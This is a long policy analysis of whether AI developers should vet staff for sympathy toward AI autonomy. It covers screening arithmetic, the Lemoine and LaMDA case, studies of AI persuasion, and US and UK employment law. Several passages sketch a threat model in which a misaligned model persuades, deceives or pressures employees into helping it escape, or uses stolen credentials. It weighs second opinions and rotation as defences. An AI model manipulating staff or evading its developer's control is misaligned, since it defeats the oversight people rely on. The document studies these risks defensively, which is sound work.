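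Martin and Mercer's criticism of questions about belief also applies to much of the interviewing and background checking that employers already do. A company could therefore decide that asking about AI has no less evidence behind it than asking about debt. That would be a reason to test both, and Martin and Mercer call for more research, including experiments.

### Screening 5,000 employees

An invented example shows what screening could achieve if sympathy did predict betrayal. A developer has 5,000 staff, 500 of them sympathetic to AI autonomy. It can expect two of its staff to be would-be offenders, and a sympathiser is 20 times as likely to be one as a non-sympathiser.

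If *q* is the chance that an employee without these sympathies is an offender, then 4,500*q* + (500 × 20*q*) = 2, which makes *q* about 1 in 7,250. The expected number of offenders is about 1.4 among the sympathisers and 0.6 among everyone else. A perfect test for sympathy would flag 500 people, of whom about 1 in 362 would be an offender, and would miss the other 0.6 offenders.

A real test would do worse because offenders could hide their views. If four in five of the offending sympathisers did so, screening would reach only about 0.3 offenders and miss 1.7. It would still flag nearly all the harmless sympathisers, including anyone who spoke as openly as xAI's Michael Druggan did, so the company would restrict about 1,800 people for each offender it reached.

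Screening can still be worthwhile even though offenders are rare and nearly everyone flagged is innocent. With a perfect test, it saves money when the loss avoided by restricting an offender is more than about 362 times the cost of restricting one person. If restricting one person costs $100,000, the loss has to exceed about $36 million, or about $180 million if four in five offenders lie. The escape of a dangerous model could cost far more than either sum.

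The calculation depends on the factor of 20, which no data support. The table below repeats the example with smaller factors and a perfect test. It also assumes that a colleague without these sympathies, who still poses the ordinary risk, takes over each restricted person's access. This assumption raises the threshold slightly.

| How much likelier a sympathiser is to offend | Expected offenders among the 500 | People flagged per offender | Screening pays if *L* exceeds |
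|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 1.4 | 362 | 382*c* |
| 5 times | 0.7 | 700 | 875*c* |
| 2 times | 0.4 | 1,375 | 2,750*c* |
| Equally likely | 0.2 | 2,500 | Never |

A factor of 20 would mean that a tenth of the staff accounted for 69% of the offenders. In Herbig's data, people with divided loyalties account for a quarter of the spies. If sympathisers also made up a quarter of the offenders at this company, the factor would be 3 and the threshold 1,500*c*. But there is no good reason to think the same share would apply to AI staff, and most of those spies acted for a country.

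If dual authorisation and similar controls already stop 99% of attempts, the threshold rises a hundredfold. Even with a factor of 20, a perfect test and a cost of $100,000 for each person restricted, the possible loss would then have to exceed about $3.8 billion. A large possible loss doesn't justify screening if sympathisers are the safer group, even for someone who fears a global catastrophe and so thinks the threshold is easy to meet.

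## Whether a misaligned AI would depend on staff who already sympathise

In the example of the 5,000 employees, sympathetic staff already hold their views when they join. But staff at an AI developer often talk to its models, and a misaligned model might win over someone who joined with no opinion about AI. It might also deceive or pressure an employee, and then the employee's sympathies would hardly matter.

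Knowing which staff already sympathise with AI autonomy has some value to a company if a misaligned model's helpers would come mainly from that group. But if almost anyone could become a helper, a company that screened out sympathisers would overestimate how safe it was.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the staff sympathise with AI autonomy, and that a model is *k* times as likely to succeed in recruiting a sympathiser as any other employee. Sympathisers would make up *k*/(*k* + 9) of its likely helpers, which is 31% if *k* is 4 and half if *k* is 9. Screening out every sympathiser would therefore remove most of the likely helpers only if *k* were above 9.

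A model might also need only one helper. Suppose that 50 people can reach the weights, that five of them are sympathisers, and that an attempt to recruit someone has a 0.1% chance of success with ordinary staff and a 0.4% chance with sympathisers. If the model tried everyone, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 6.3% chance of recruiting at least one person. Replacing the five sympathisers with ordinary staff would lower that chance to 4.9%. Cutting the group to ten people, including one sympathiser, would lower it to 1.3%.

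No known study has measured *k*. The nearest evidence comes from one engineer at Google, experiments on persuasion, and users who protested when OpenAI withdrew a model they liked.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that its unreleased chatbot system, LaMDA, was a person. He had worked at the company since 2015, and his job was to test LaMDA for bias. He describes one such test in Mind Matters News' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023). He would have LaMDA finish a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then change the man's age or race and see whether the story changed.

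Lemoine also tested the AI with questions about religion and kept talking to it out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). He calls himself a Christian mystic priest and did not think it was his place to tell God where souls could be put.

Lemoine first made his case inside the company. His *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a document marked confidential, presents an edited interview that he and an unnamed collaborator held with LaMDA in March 2022. In the introduction, they concede that they could not settle the question. During the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA that he aimed to convince more engineers that it was a person, and promised to do everything he could to make sure that others treated it well. He had no power to make the whole company keep that promise. He shared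 the document with senior executives in April, and by his account a vice president laughed at him.

Lemoine then invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA, and he maintains that LaMDA chose to hire the man (Lodewick, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, 2022). Google denied his claim that it had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Lemoine also gave documents to a US senator's office, saying they showed religious discrimination in Google's technology. On 11 June he published the interview. In a post that SFist (2022) reproduces, he wrote that Google might call this sharing its property, but that he called it sharing a discussion with a coworker.

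Google put him on paid leave in early June. He announced it on 6 June, five days before he published the interview, according to CNN (2022), though some reports place the leave after publication. IT World Canada's *Google AI engineer put on leave for violating privacy policy*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the leave was for breaching confidentiality by consulting outsiders, not for his views. Google also objected to his attempt to find LaMDA a lawyer and his contacts with the House Judiciary Committee, according to Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (2022).

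Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded" and saying he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies". In a fuller statement, quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, it added that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that it had spent many months discussing the matter with him. Outside experts overwhelmingly agreed with Google about LaMDA. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the technology, pointed out that such systems predict patterns in human writing, so it was no surprise that LaMDA could imitate a person convincingly.

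### What vetting would have told Google

Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was a person is separate from his breach of confidentiality. Another engineer could have held the same belief and kept the document inside Google. Someone who thought LaMDA was only a program could have leaked the document because they feared what Google would do with LaMDA. Lemoine told Mind Matters News that he released it because creating intelligent entities is "no longer a private decision", a reason someone could give whether or not they thought LaMDA was a person.

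Google said it dismissed Lemoine for his conduct, whereas Michael Druggan says xAI dismissed him for his opinions. The public mostly has to rely on Google's own account of its reasons, and a company embarrassed by an employee's views would also prefer to cite a policy. Still, Lemoine does not dispute that he released an internal document.

Vetting in 2015 would probably have missed him. Google first described LaMDA publicly in 2021, and he says his belief came from talking to it. His document states that none of the earlier conversational systems was sentient, so an honest answer about the chatbots of 2015 would have sounded ordinary. An interviewer might have treated his religion as a warning sign, but the same test would have flagged many believers who never thought a chatbot had a soul.

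Defenders of screening can cite Google's statement that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody except Lemoine had claimed it seemed alive. So something about Lemoine probably mattered, and some people may be much easier to persuade than others. But asking staff about AI rights might not identify them. Google's statement also covers only people who spoke up, and Lemoine's collaborator helped produce a document arguing that LaMDA's case deserved a hearing.

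By April 2022 Google did not need to screen Lemoine, because he had already told its executives what he thought. If his story about the lawyer is true, the company's problem was that an outsider could talk to an unreleased system from an employee's home. Technical limits on who could use LaMDA and from where would have prevented that conversation, whatever Lemoine believed.

He also stopped well short of helping an AI escape. Google accused him of disclosing information, not of copying LaMDA or weakening a safeguard. The case shows that a trained engineer with inside access could come to act on a model's behalf and risk his job for it, but not how much further he would have gone or what a model with aims of its own could have got him to do. CNN reports that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team before they left, had warned the company that people could come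 to believe the technology was sentient.

### How well AI persuades

Models have become far more capable since LaMDA. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

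The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. Every group of humans moved them less than the AI systems did, even though the researchers paid most of these groups well and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
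| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since whether they felt a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

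In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, while an AI increased it by 21 pence.

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Initial opposition therefore gave people only weak protection against persuasion by an AI, at least on questions of British policy. Nobody in the experiments argued for AI rights, so the figures don't measure how much easier it would be to persuade someone who already favoured them.

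Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But each conversation was short, and an engineer may work with a model every day for a year. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

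### Users who defended GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a model without any sign that it is trying to persuade them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Many users objected under the slogan "keep4o", and the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It later announced that software developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February 2026, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts.

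Some of the reaction to GPT-4o's removal resembled grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares responses in Japanese and English, quotes a user who wrote that it "feels like losing a companion". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts and finds signs of personal attachment to the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had practical complaints. One business, for example, had built its routines around GPT-4o and lost it without notice.

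*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of about 57,400 posts that its researchers could classify by theme. About 11% concerned collective action to keep the model, and nearly 10% concerned user rights and the governance of AI. Demanding rights for users is different from demanding freedom for the model. Many of the protesters wanted OpenAI to give them a choice of product, and probably would not consider themselves supporters of AI autonomy.

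These studies show that members of the public, whom no employer has vetted, can become attached to a model, and that their complaints can make a company delay its retirement. Because the studies count posts from a protest, they cannot show what share of all users felt attached. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. A misaligned model with many devoted users might not need sympathetic staff.

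### From users to staff with access

Staff differ from both groups. The people in the experiments were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about matters on which they could change their minds without consequence. An engineer who helped a model escape would risk prison and would have to take several deliberate steps that colleagues might notice. Persuading someone to do that is far harder than shifting their opinion of a policy by 13 points or getting 21 pence out of them.

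Staff also know how models work, which might make them harder to persuade. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the policy (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0), but this doesn't show that knowledge of AI helps. Lemoine knew a great deal about LaMDA and still believed it. Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not help staff much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

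Other differences make staff easier to influence. Staff spend much longer with models, rely on them for technical advice, and may be unable to check every claim. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, expect that some employees might become an AI's advocates in good faith. This is a prediction about future systems rather than a report of an observed case.

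A model may also need nobody's support, since it could use stolen credentials, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

On this evidence, it seems at least as plausible that a misaligned AI would get help from staff it had won over as from staff who already sympathised. Lemoine was won over, the experiments moved people who started out opposed, and users became attached to GPT-4o by using it. But nearly all of Lemoine's colleagues were unmoved, so we can't conclude that anyone could be won over. The value of *k* could well be above 1, though it would have to be much higher for screening to remove most of the danger.

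### Policies for each possibility

If a misaligned AI would get help mainly from staff who already sympathised with AI autonomy, a developer could reasonably ask candidates about their sympathies when filling the few posts with access to the weights. It would still have to decide which views count, allow for people who lie, and ask again once staff had worked with a model for a while.

If any member of staff could end up helping a misaligned AI, the developer should protect everyone who works closely with models. The obvious measures are support, rotation and second opinions, but the case for them is inferred from the evidence above, and none of these studies tested them on staff.

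Support would mean that an engineer could tell someone a model had begun to seem like a person without losing their job. Lemoine told Google in April, which gave it time to respond before June. A colleague with the right expertise could have offered to test LaMDA's claims about itself with him, after they agreed on what result would change either of their minds. This might not have satisfied him, and Google says it did engage with him at length. But early notice would still give a company time to review the person's access.

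Rotation would limit how long anyone works with a single model. Opinions faded in the follow-up, which gives rotation some support, though a break after a 14-minute chat is weak evidence about a break after a year. Rotation would also move away the engineer who knows a model best, who is often the first to notice when it behaves strangely. A developer could rotate the people who approve changes to a model's safeguards more often than the people who study it.

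Second opinions are probably the most important safeguard. When an employee proposes to give a model more access or less monitoring, a colleague who has not discussed the change with the model should decide from a short written case, without asking the same model to check it. This would remove the speed and volume that seemed to give AI its advantage in the experiments, and leave time to check the facts. It would also work against an employee who was sympathetic before being hired, so the company would benefit even without knowing *k*.

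## What employers and governments may lawfully ask about beliefs

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution protects freedom of speech and religion against governments, but not against private employers. Supporters of AI rights could rely on it if a federal agency refused to employ them, but would need a statute that protects them if an AI company turned them away on its own initiative. According to the law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2025), roughly half the states limit private restrictions on speech and politics, especially by employers.

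No court appears to have ruled on beliefs about AI, so applying these laws to views on AI rights or successionism requires reasoning from cases about other beliefs. Most of the laws restrict how an employer uses an answer more than they restrict asking the question. An interviewer may break no rule by asking about AI rights, but if the company then rejects the applicant, the question becomes evidence of why it did so.

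### Political activity in California and New York

Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code bars any rule or policy that prevents employees from taking part in politics, or that tends "to control or direct" their political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to push staff towards or away from a political activity.

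The leading interpretation comes from a 1979 case against a telephone company that allegedly refused to hire openly gay people. The California Supreme Court held that political activity goes beyond party politics and includes supporting a cause and taking some action to persuade others. It counted the campaign for gay equality as political activity. The court also applied the law to job applicants, although the sections mention only employees, as Volokh notes in *Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity*, a 2012 survey.

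An engineer who asks legislators to let AI systems own property is probably engaged in political activity. A campaign about how the engineer's own employer treats its models is less certain to count. Some courts have excluded efforts to improve labour conditions at a particular employer from that category, along with advocacy of violence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Laws Protecting Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity Against Employer Retaliation*.

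Successionism is harder to classify. The California Supreme Court tied the word "political" to the orderly conduct of government in *Lockheed Aircraft Corp. v. Superior Court* (1946), and someone can believe that AI should succeed humanity without proposing any law. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI deserves freedom, but has never tried to persuade anyone, may not have engaged in any activity. California law might therefore protect a campaigner better than a colleague who quietly holds the same opinion. The colleague's lawyer could reply that a known ban on sympathisers discourages all staff from campaigning.

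A written screening rule would be easier to challenge than a single dismissal because Section 1101 covers a "rule, regulation, or policy". One federal court in California held that an individual act of retaliation was not enough. But The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a case against the supermarket chain Safeway in which firing one employee for opposing same-sex marriage could imply a policy against that view. If California law covered Michael Druggan's dismissal by xAI, he would have to show that his posts were political and that xAI had a policy against the views in them.

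Neither section contains an exception for activities that conflict with the employer's business, as an employer might argue campaigning for AI freedom does. One federal judge inferred an exception for activities "patently in conflict with the employer's interests", but Volokh thinks the judge misread an earlier case, and he had found no state court that agreed. Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester* is more cautious and warns employees that they may lose their jobs if their politics significantly disrupt the business.

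The employer's motive also matters. Plaintiff Magazine's *Let's talk politics* explains that a neutral policy has a better chance in court than one that seems intolerant of a particular viewpoint. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by asking everyone responsible for shutting down AI systems whether they would carry out a proper order to do so than by asking whether they sympathise with AI.

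*Lockheed* may help developers that work for the military. Eighteen former employees sued the aircraft maker, which replied that its government contracts required it to keep out people of doubtful loyalty. The court found that section 1101 did not stop a producer of vital war materials from dismissing someone "whose loyalty to the United States has not been established" to the employer's satisfaction. A developer with defence contracts could cite this passage more easily against an employee who supported a foreign power than against a patriotic engineer who thinks models deserve rights.

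New York protects much less. Labor Law section 201-d defines political activities as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising funds for a candidate, party or political advocacy group (New York State Senate, *Discrimination against the engagement in certain activities*, 2023). To be protected, the activity must be legal and take place outside working hours, away from the employer's premises and without its equipment. An employee who raised money for an AI rights group could qualify, but one who only wrote essays for it probably could not. The section also protects recreational activities, including reading, so an employee who attended a weekend book club on AI succession might have a stronger claim than one who wrote essays.

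The New York law has an exception for activity that creates a "material conflict of interest" with the employer's trade secrets or proprietary or business interests. A state appeal court applied it broadly in 1998, when it let the German National Tourist Office dismiss an employee who had become known as a translator of Holocaust revisionist articles. Volokh presumes that the court feared public hostility to the office. On that reading, a developer could argue that an employee who raises money to outlaw deleting models has such a conflict. The argument would be weaker against someone who raises money for research on model welfare, especially if the developer funds such research itself.

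Utah law might protect sympathisers better. A state statute protects lawful expression of "religious, political, or personal convictions" outside work, unless that expression directly conflicts with the employer's essential business interests.

### Religious belief under federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most American employers from discriminating based on religion, and courts don't confine religion to established churches. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), a case about conscientious objectors, the Supreme Court asked whether a sincere belief held a place in the person's life parallel to the one belief in God holds for others. The federal agency that enforces Title VII counts moral beliefs as religious if people hold them with the strength of traditional religious views, but it excludes purely political philosophies and personal preferences.

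Some courts use a more structured test, asking whether the belief addresses fundamental questions, whether it belongs to a comprehensive system of beliefs, and whether it has outward signs such as ceremonies or clergy. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), a federal appeal court applied this test to a hospital worker who had refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might harm him. The court ruled against him because his objection was medical and was not part of a broader belief system.

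Blake Lemoine's belief that Google's LaMDA had a soul drew on his Christianity, so a court would probably treat it as religious. A secular engineer who thinks that any conscious system deserves rights would have a weaker claim under either test. Successionism addresses fundamental questions, and for a few people it may be a complete account of life's purpose, but most successionists have nothing resembling a church.

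Title VII protects religious beliefs even when other people find them repugnant. In *Peterson v. Wilmur Communications* (2002), a federal court in Wisconsin ruled for a member of a white supremacist creed whose employer had removed him from a supervisory post after a newspaper wrote about his beliefs. The employer doubted that he could treat staff fairly, but it had acted on his beliefs, not on anything he had done at work. A developer that removed a religious successionist from a safety team for a similar reason could face the same argument.

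Title VII also requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless the burden would be substantial, as the Supreme Court held in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). If an engineer had a religious objection to shutting down a model, a developer might have to give the task to a colleague. The developer would not have to keep the engineer as its only shutdown operator or excuse a leak because the motive was religious.

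### The Grainger criteria in the United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical as well as religious beliefs, which matters to AI staff because Google DeepMind is based in London. Tribunals decide which beliefs qualify using five criteria from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, claimed that the company had made him redundant because he believed in man-made climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify. No tribunal appears to have ruled on beliefs about AI rights or successionism, so the law is unsettled on whether they qualify.

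The person must genuinely hold the belief. An engineer who has argued for AI rights for years would easily meet this requirement, but someone who first mentioned them at a disciplinary hearing might not.

The view must be a belief, not an opinion based on the present state of information. "This model is conscious" and "AI will replace humanity" look like opinions, because new evidence could overturn them. "Any being that can suffer deserves rights" looks more like a belief. The distinction is not sharp, since Nicholson's belief also rested on scientific evidence.

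The belief must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour. In 2020 a tribunal accepted ethical veganism, which concerns how people treat animals, and a belief in AI rights could qualify for similar reasons. Successionism concerns whether human life should continue, which is plainly a weighty question. An employer might still object that a future centuries away has little to do with how anyone behaves now.

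The belief must also be cogent, serious, cohesive and important. A detailed case for AI rights, such as Salib and Goldstein's, would probably meet this standard, but fondness for one chatbot would not. Scott Alexander's version of successionism, which includes conditions about consciousness and individuality, would be more likely to meet it than a slogan about intelligence winning.

Finally, the belief must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with the fundamental rights of others. A belief in AI rights should usually pass, because a person can want AI systems to own property without wanting to take anything from humans. Successionism could fail, and a belief that people should be killed to make room for AI surely would. But in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), the appeal tribunal held that this test excludes only beliefs that are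 comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, or that support violence or hatred in the gravest forms.

Someone who would accept a peaceful end to humanity, if better minds followed, does not support violence or hatred. An employer could reply that human dignity means little if humanity is replaceable. Under *Forstater*, milder versions of this belief would probably withstand that objection. Druggan's posts are harder to judge, because he seemed to accept that people might be harmed against their will.

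Protection for a belief doesn't cover every way of expressing it. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may act against objectionable expression of a protected belief only if its response is proportionate. A developer could perhaps warn an engineer who insulted colleagues by calling them "speciesist", but dismissal would be harder to defend.

If a belief qualifies for protection, refusing someone a job because of it is normally unlawful. The employer could argue that the job requires someone without that belief, but would have to show that the requirement was proportionate. This argument might succeed for the head of a shutdown team, though asking whether candidates are willing to do the work would be less intrusive and so easier to justify. The Act also permits proportionate measures to safeguard national security. Data protection law gives extra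 protection to records of political opinions and philosophical beliefs, so a British developer would need a specific legal ground to keep a list of staff who sympathised with AI.

### What changes when the government takes part

In June 2026 President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't require companies to accept the help, and it gives no criteria for judging staff.

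Another part of the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include making AI "steerable, and controllable". It does not connect this penalty to vetting, but a company that depends on federal contracts might hesitate to ignore an official's advice about an employee.

The Constitution could apply to a private company's decision if the government coerced or significantly encouraged it, because *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) makes the government responsible for such decisions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing views on the government's behalf. An employee would struggle to blame an agency for the company's decision if the agency had only checked names against intelligence files, but would have a much stronger case if it had told the company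 to remove supporters of AI rights or lose a contract.

American courts faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In 1949 Cutter Laboratories, a private drug maker in California, dismissed Doris Walker, a label clerk and union president. The company said she was a communist, that she had lied on her job application, and that its products required special precautions against sabotage. California's highest court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that "acts of sabotage by Communists are reasonably to be expected" whenever their leaders ordered them. In 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene, treating the case as a dispute over the meaning of a local employment contract.

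Justice William Douglas dissented. He accepted that a drug factory might need to screen its staff, but there was no evidence that Walker had sabotaged anything, and the company had known about her politics for two years. He also wrote that neither a state nor the federal government could impose a political test on workers in defence plants.

In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on members of certain communist organisations working in defence facilities. The ban applied even to passive members, members who disagreed with the organisation's unlawful aims, and people in jobs that were not sensitive. The court left room for narrower laws to protect sensitive posts. A federal rule against all AI sympathisers at AI companies would have the same faults, and would be harder to defend because most sympathisers belong to no organisation with unlawful aims.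 A rule that denied access to model weights to people who had praised stealing them would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

The US government may ask about some things that it may not punish. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed background checks on contract staff at a space laboratory, including open-ended questions to their referees. That case concerned privacy, not freedom of belief. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the court struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organisation they had joined or supported in the previous five years. A federal form that asked AI engineers to list every group they supported would be open to the same objection.

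Government involvement can also weaken an employee's other protections. Section 201-d gives New York employers a defence if they believed a government mandate required their action. Title VII has an exception for jobs covered by a national security programme under a statute or executive order. An employee might therefore lose a claim against the company and have to bring a constitutional claim against the government, where judges often defer to security officials.

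### The dispute over foreign staff

On 12 June 2026, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. American export law already treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export. But National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

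Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft of that month's executive order on AI, according to a source quoted in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026).

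Anthropic believed the order was a response to what it considered a minor technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. If so, the order shut out foreign engineers because of a flaw in the model, without evidence about the engineers themselves.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for assessing people individually. It notes that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and warns that excluding them would send talent to competitors. Companies that handle controlled technology already have written plans limiting who can see what. Under one set of arms-export rules, some employers don't rely on nationality alone and look for a person's "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents.

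Just Security proposes only basic checks for most staff, with the most rigorous scrutiny reserved for the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards. It acknowledges that the law still treats some groups differently. For example, the arms-export rules set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer might have to exclude them from tests designed to produce information about weapons.

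Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone for a job must disclose the nature of the inquiry, obtain written permission and let the person request the report. One counterespionage specialist told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company can't share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send companies only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but a rejected engineer might have no way to correct a mistake.

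The case for assessing people individually is at least as strong for beliefs as for nationality. Nationality is a recorded fact, whereas a company would have to infer sympathy for AI from essays, jokes and conference attendance. Even nationality does not always show who a rule covers. Mint reports that after the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan was arrested, the advocacy group Humans First warned about foreign nationals at AI companies. But Alfozan was a lawful permanent resident, and export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a screen based on those rules would not have excluded him.

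### Whistleblowers who act for an AI's sake

An employee might tell outsiders about a model because they think the company is mistreating it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some disclosures by employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Catastrophic risks include the risk that a model will evade its developer's control and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

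Suppose a safety tester reports that engineers are causing a model to suffer. SB 53 would not protect that report on its own, because the law covers danger to people. The report could qualify if the tester also had reasonable cause to think that the tests were teaching the model to escape and could lead to a catastrophe. This would be true even if the tester cared mainly about the model, because protection depends on what the report discloses.

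SB 53 also limits protection to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can deal with the problem. It gives no general protection for talking to journalists, and it would not have covered Lemoine's publication of his interview with LaMDA even if it had existed in 2022. It also would not excuse copying a model's weights to a private server. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but they must usually report a suspected breach of the law, and no law yet forbids cruelty to a model.

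New York's general law protects employees who report suspected illegality or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. British law covers dangers to the health or safety of "any individual", along with crimes and other breaches of legal duty. A tribunal would be unlikely to treat a model as an individual. In all three places, a sympathiser who wants legal protection should use an approved channel to report any danger that people face.

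### How the four policies compare

The assessments in the table are inferences from the laws and cases above. Title VII also applies in California and New York when the belief is religious.

| Policy | California | New York | United Kingdom | Required by the US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to hire sympathisers | Risky if they campaign; unclear if they only hold the belief | Usually lawful, except over protected fundraising or campaigning that creates no conflict of interest | Probably unlawful if the belief meets the *Grainger* criteria | Probably unconstitutional if it covers every post |
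| Barring them from certain roles | Risky if based on campaigning; safer if based on willingness to do the job | As for hiring | Needs proof that the job requires it | More defensible for sensitive posts and with evidence about the person |
| Monitoring them more closely | Safer if everyone in the role faces the same checks | As for hiring | Risky if belief is the trigger; data protection law also applies | Open to challenge if opinion alone is the trigger |
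| Requiring them to disclose their views | Risky if staff must declare causes or affiliations | Asking is probably lawful; using the answer may not be | Needs a specific legal ground for keeping the records | Open to challenge if the questions are broad |

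## What screening costs in trust, hiring and internal warnings

A lawful screening policy can still do a developer more harm than good. The earlier calculations counted only the cost of restricting or replacing a sympathiser and left out how colleagues and job applicants react to such a policy. No known study has measured these reactions at an AI developer. The closest evidence concerns ordinary workplaces that monitor their staff and scientists in the United States who came under suspicion because of their ties to China.

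### The effects of monitoring

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 samples from studies of electronic monitoring, which is employers' use of tools such as computers and cameras to record how people work. The table gives the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

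| Outcome | Samples | People (approximate) | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff, and half of all staff broke rules, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that 54.5% of the monitored staff broke rules, compared with 45.5% of the rest.

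The misconduct in these studies was reported by the staff themselves or their coworkers, and included things like wasting time online, which is very different from copying model weights. The figures also don't prove that monitoring causes misconduct. Nearly all the evidence on this point comes from existing workplaces, not laboratory experiments, and employers may monitor people most closely where they already misbehave. Results varied so much between studies that monitoring is probably associated with less misconduct in some workplaces.

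Siegel and colleagues suggest that monitoring could backfire because staff see it as a sign of distrust and retaliate against their employer. EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, a repost of a Harvard Business Review article, gives a different explanation, that monitored people feel less responsible for their actions and so become more willing to do things they would normally consider immoral. The effect is weaker among employees who feel their employer treats them fairly.

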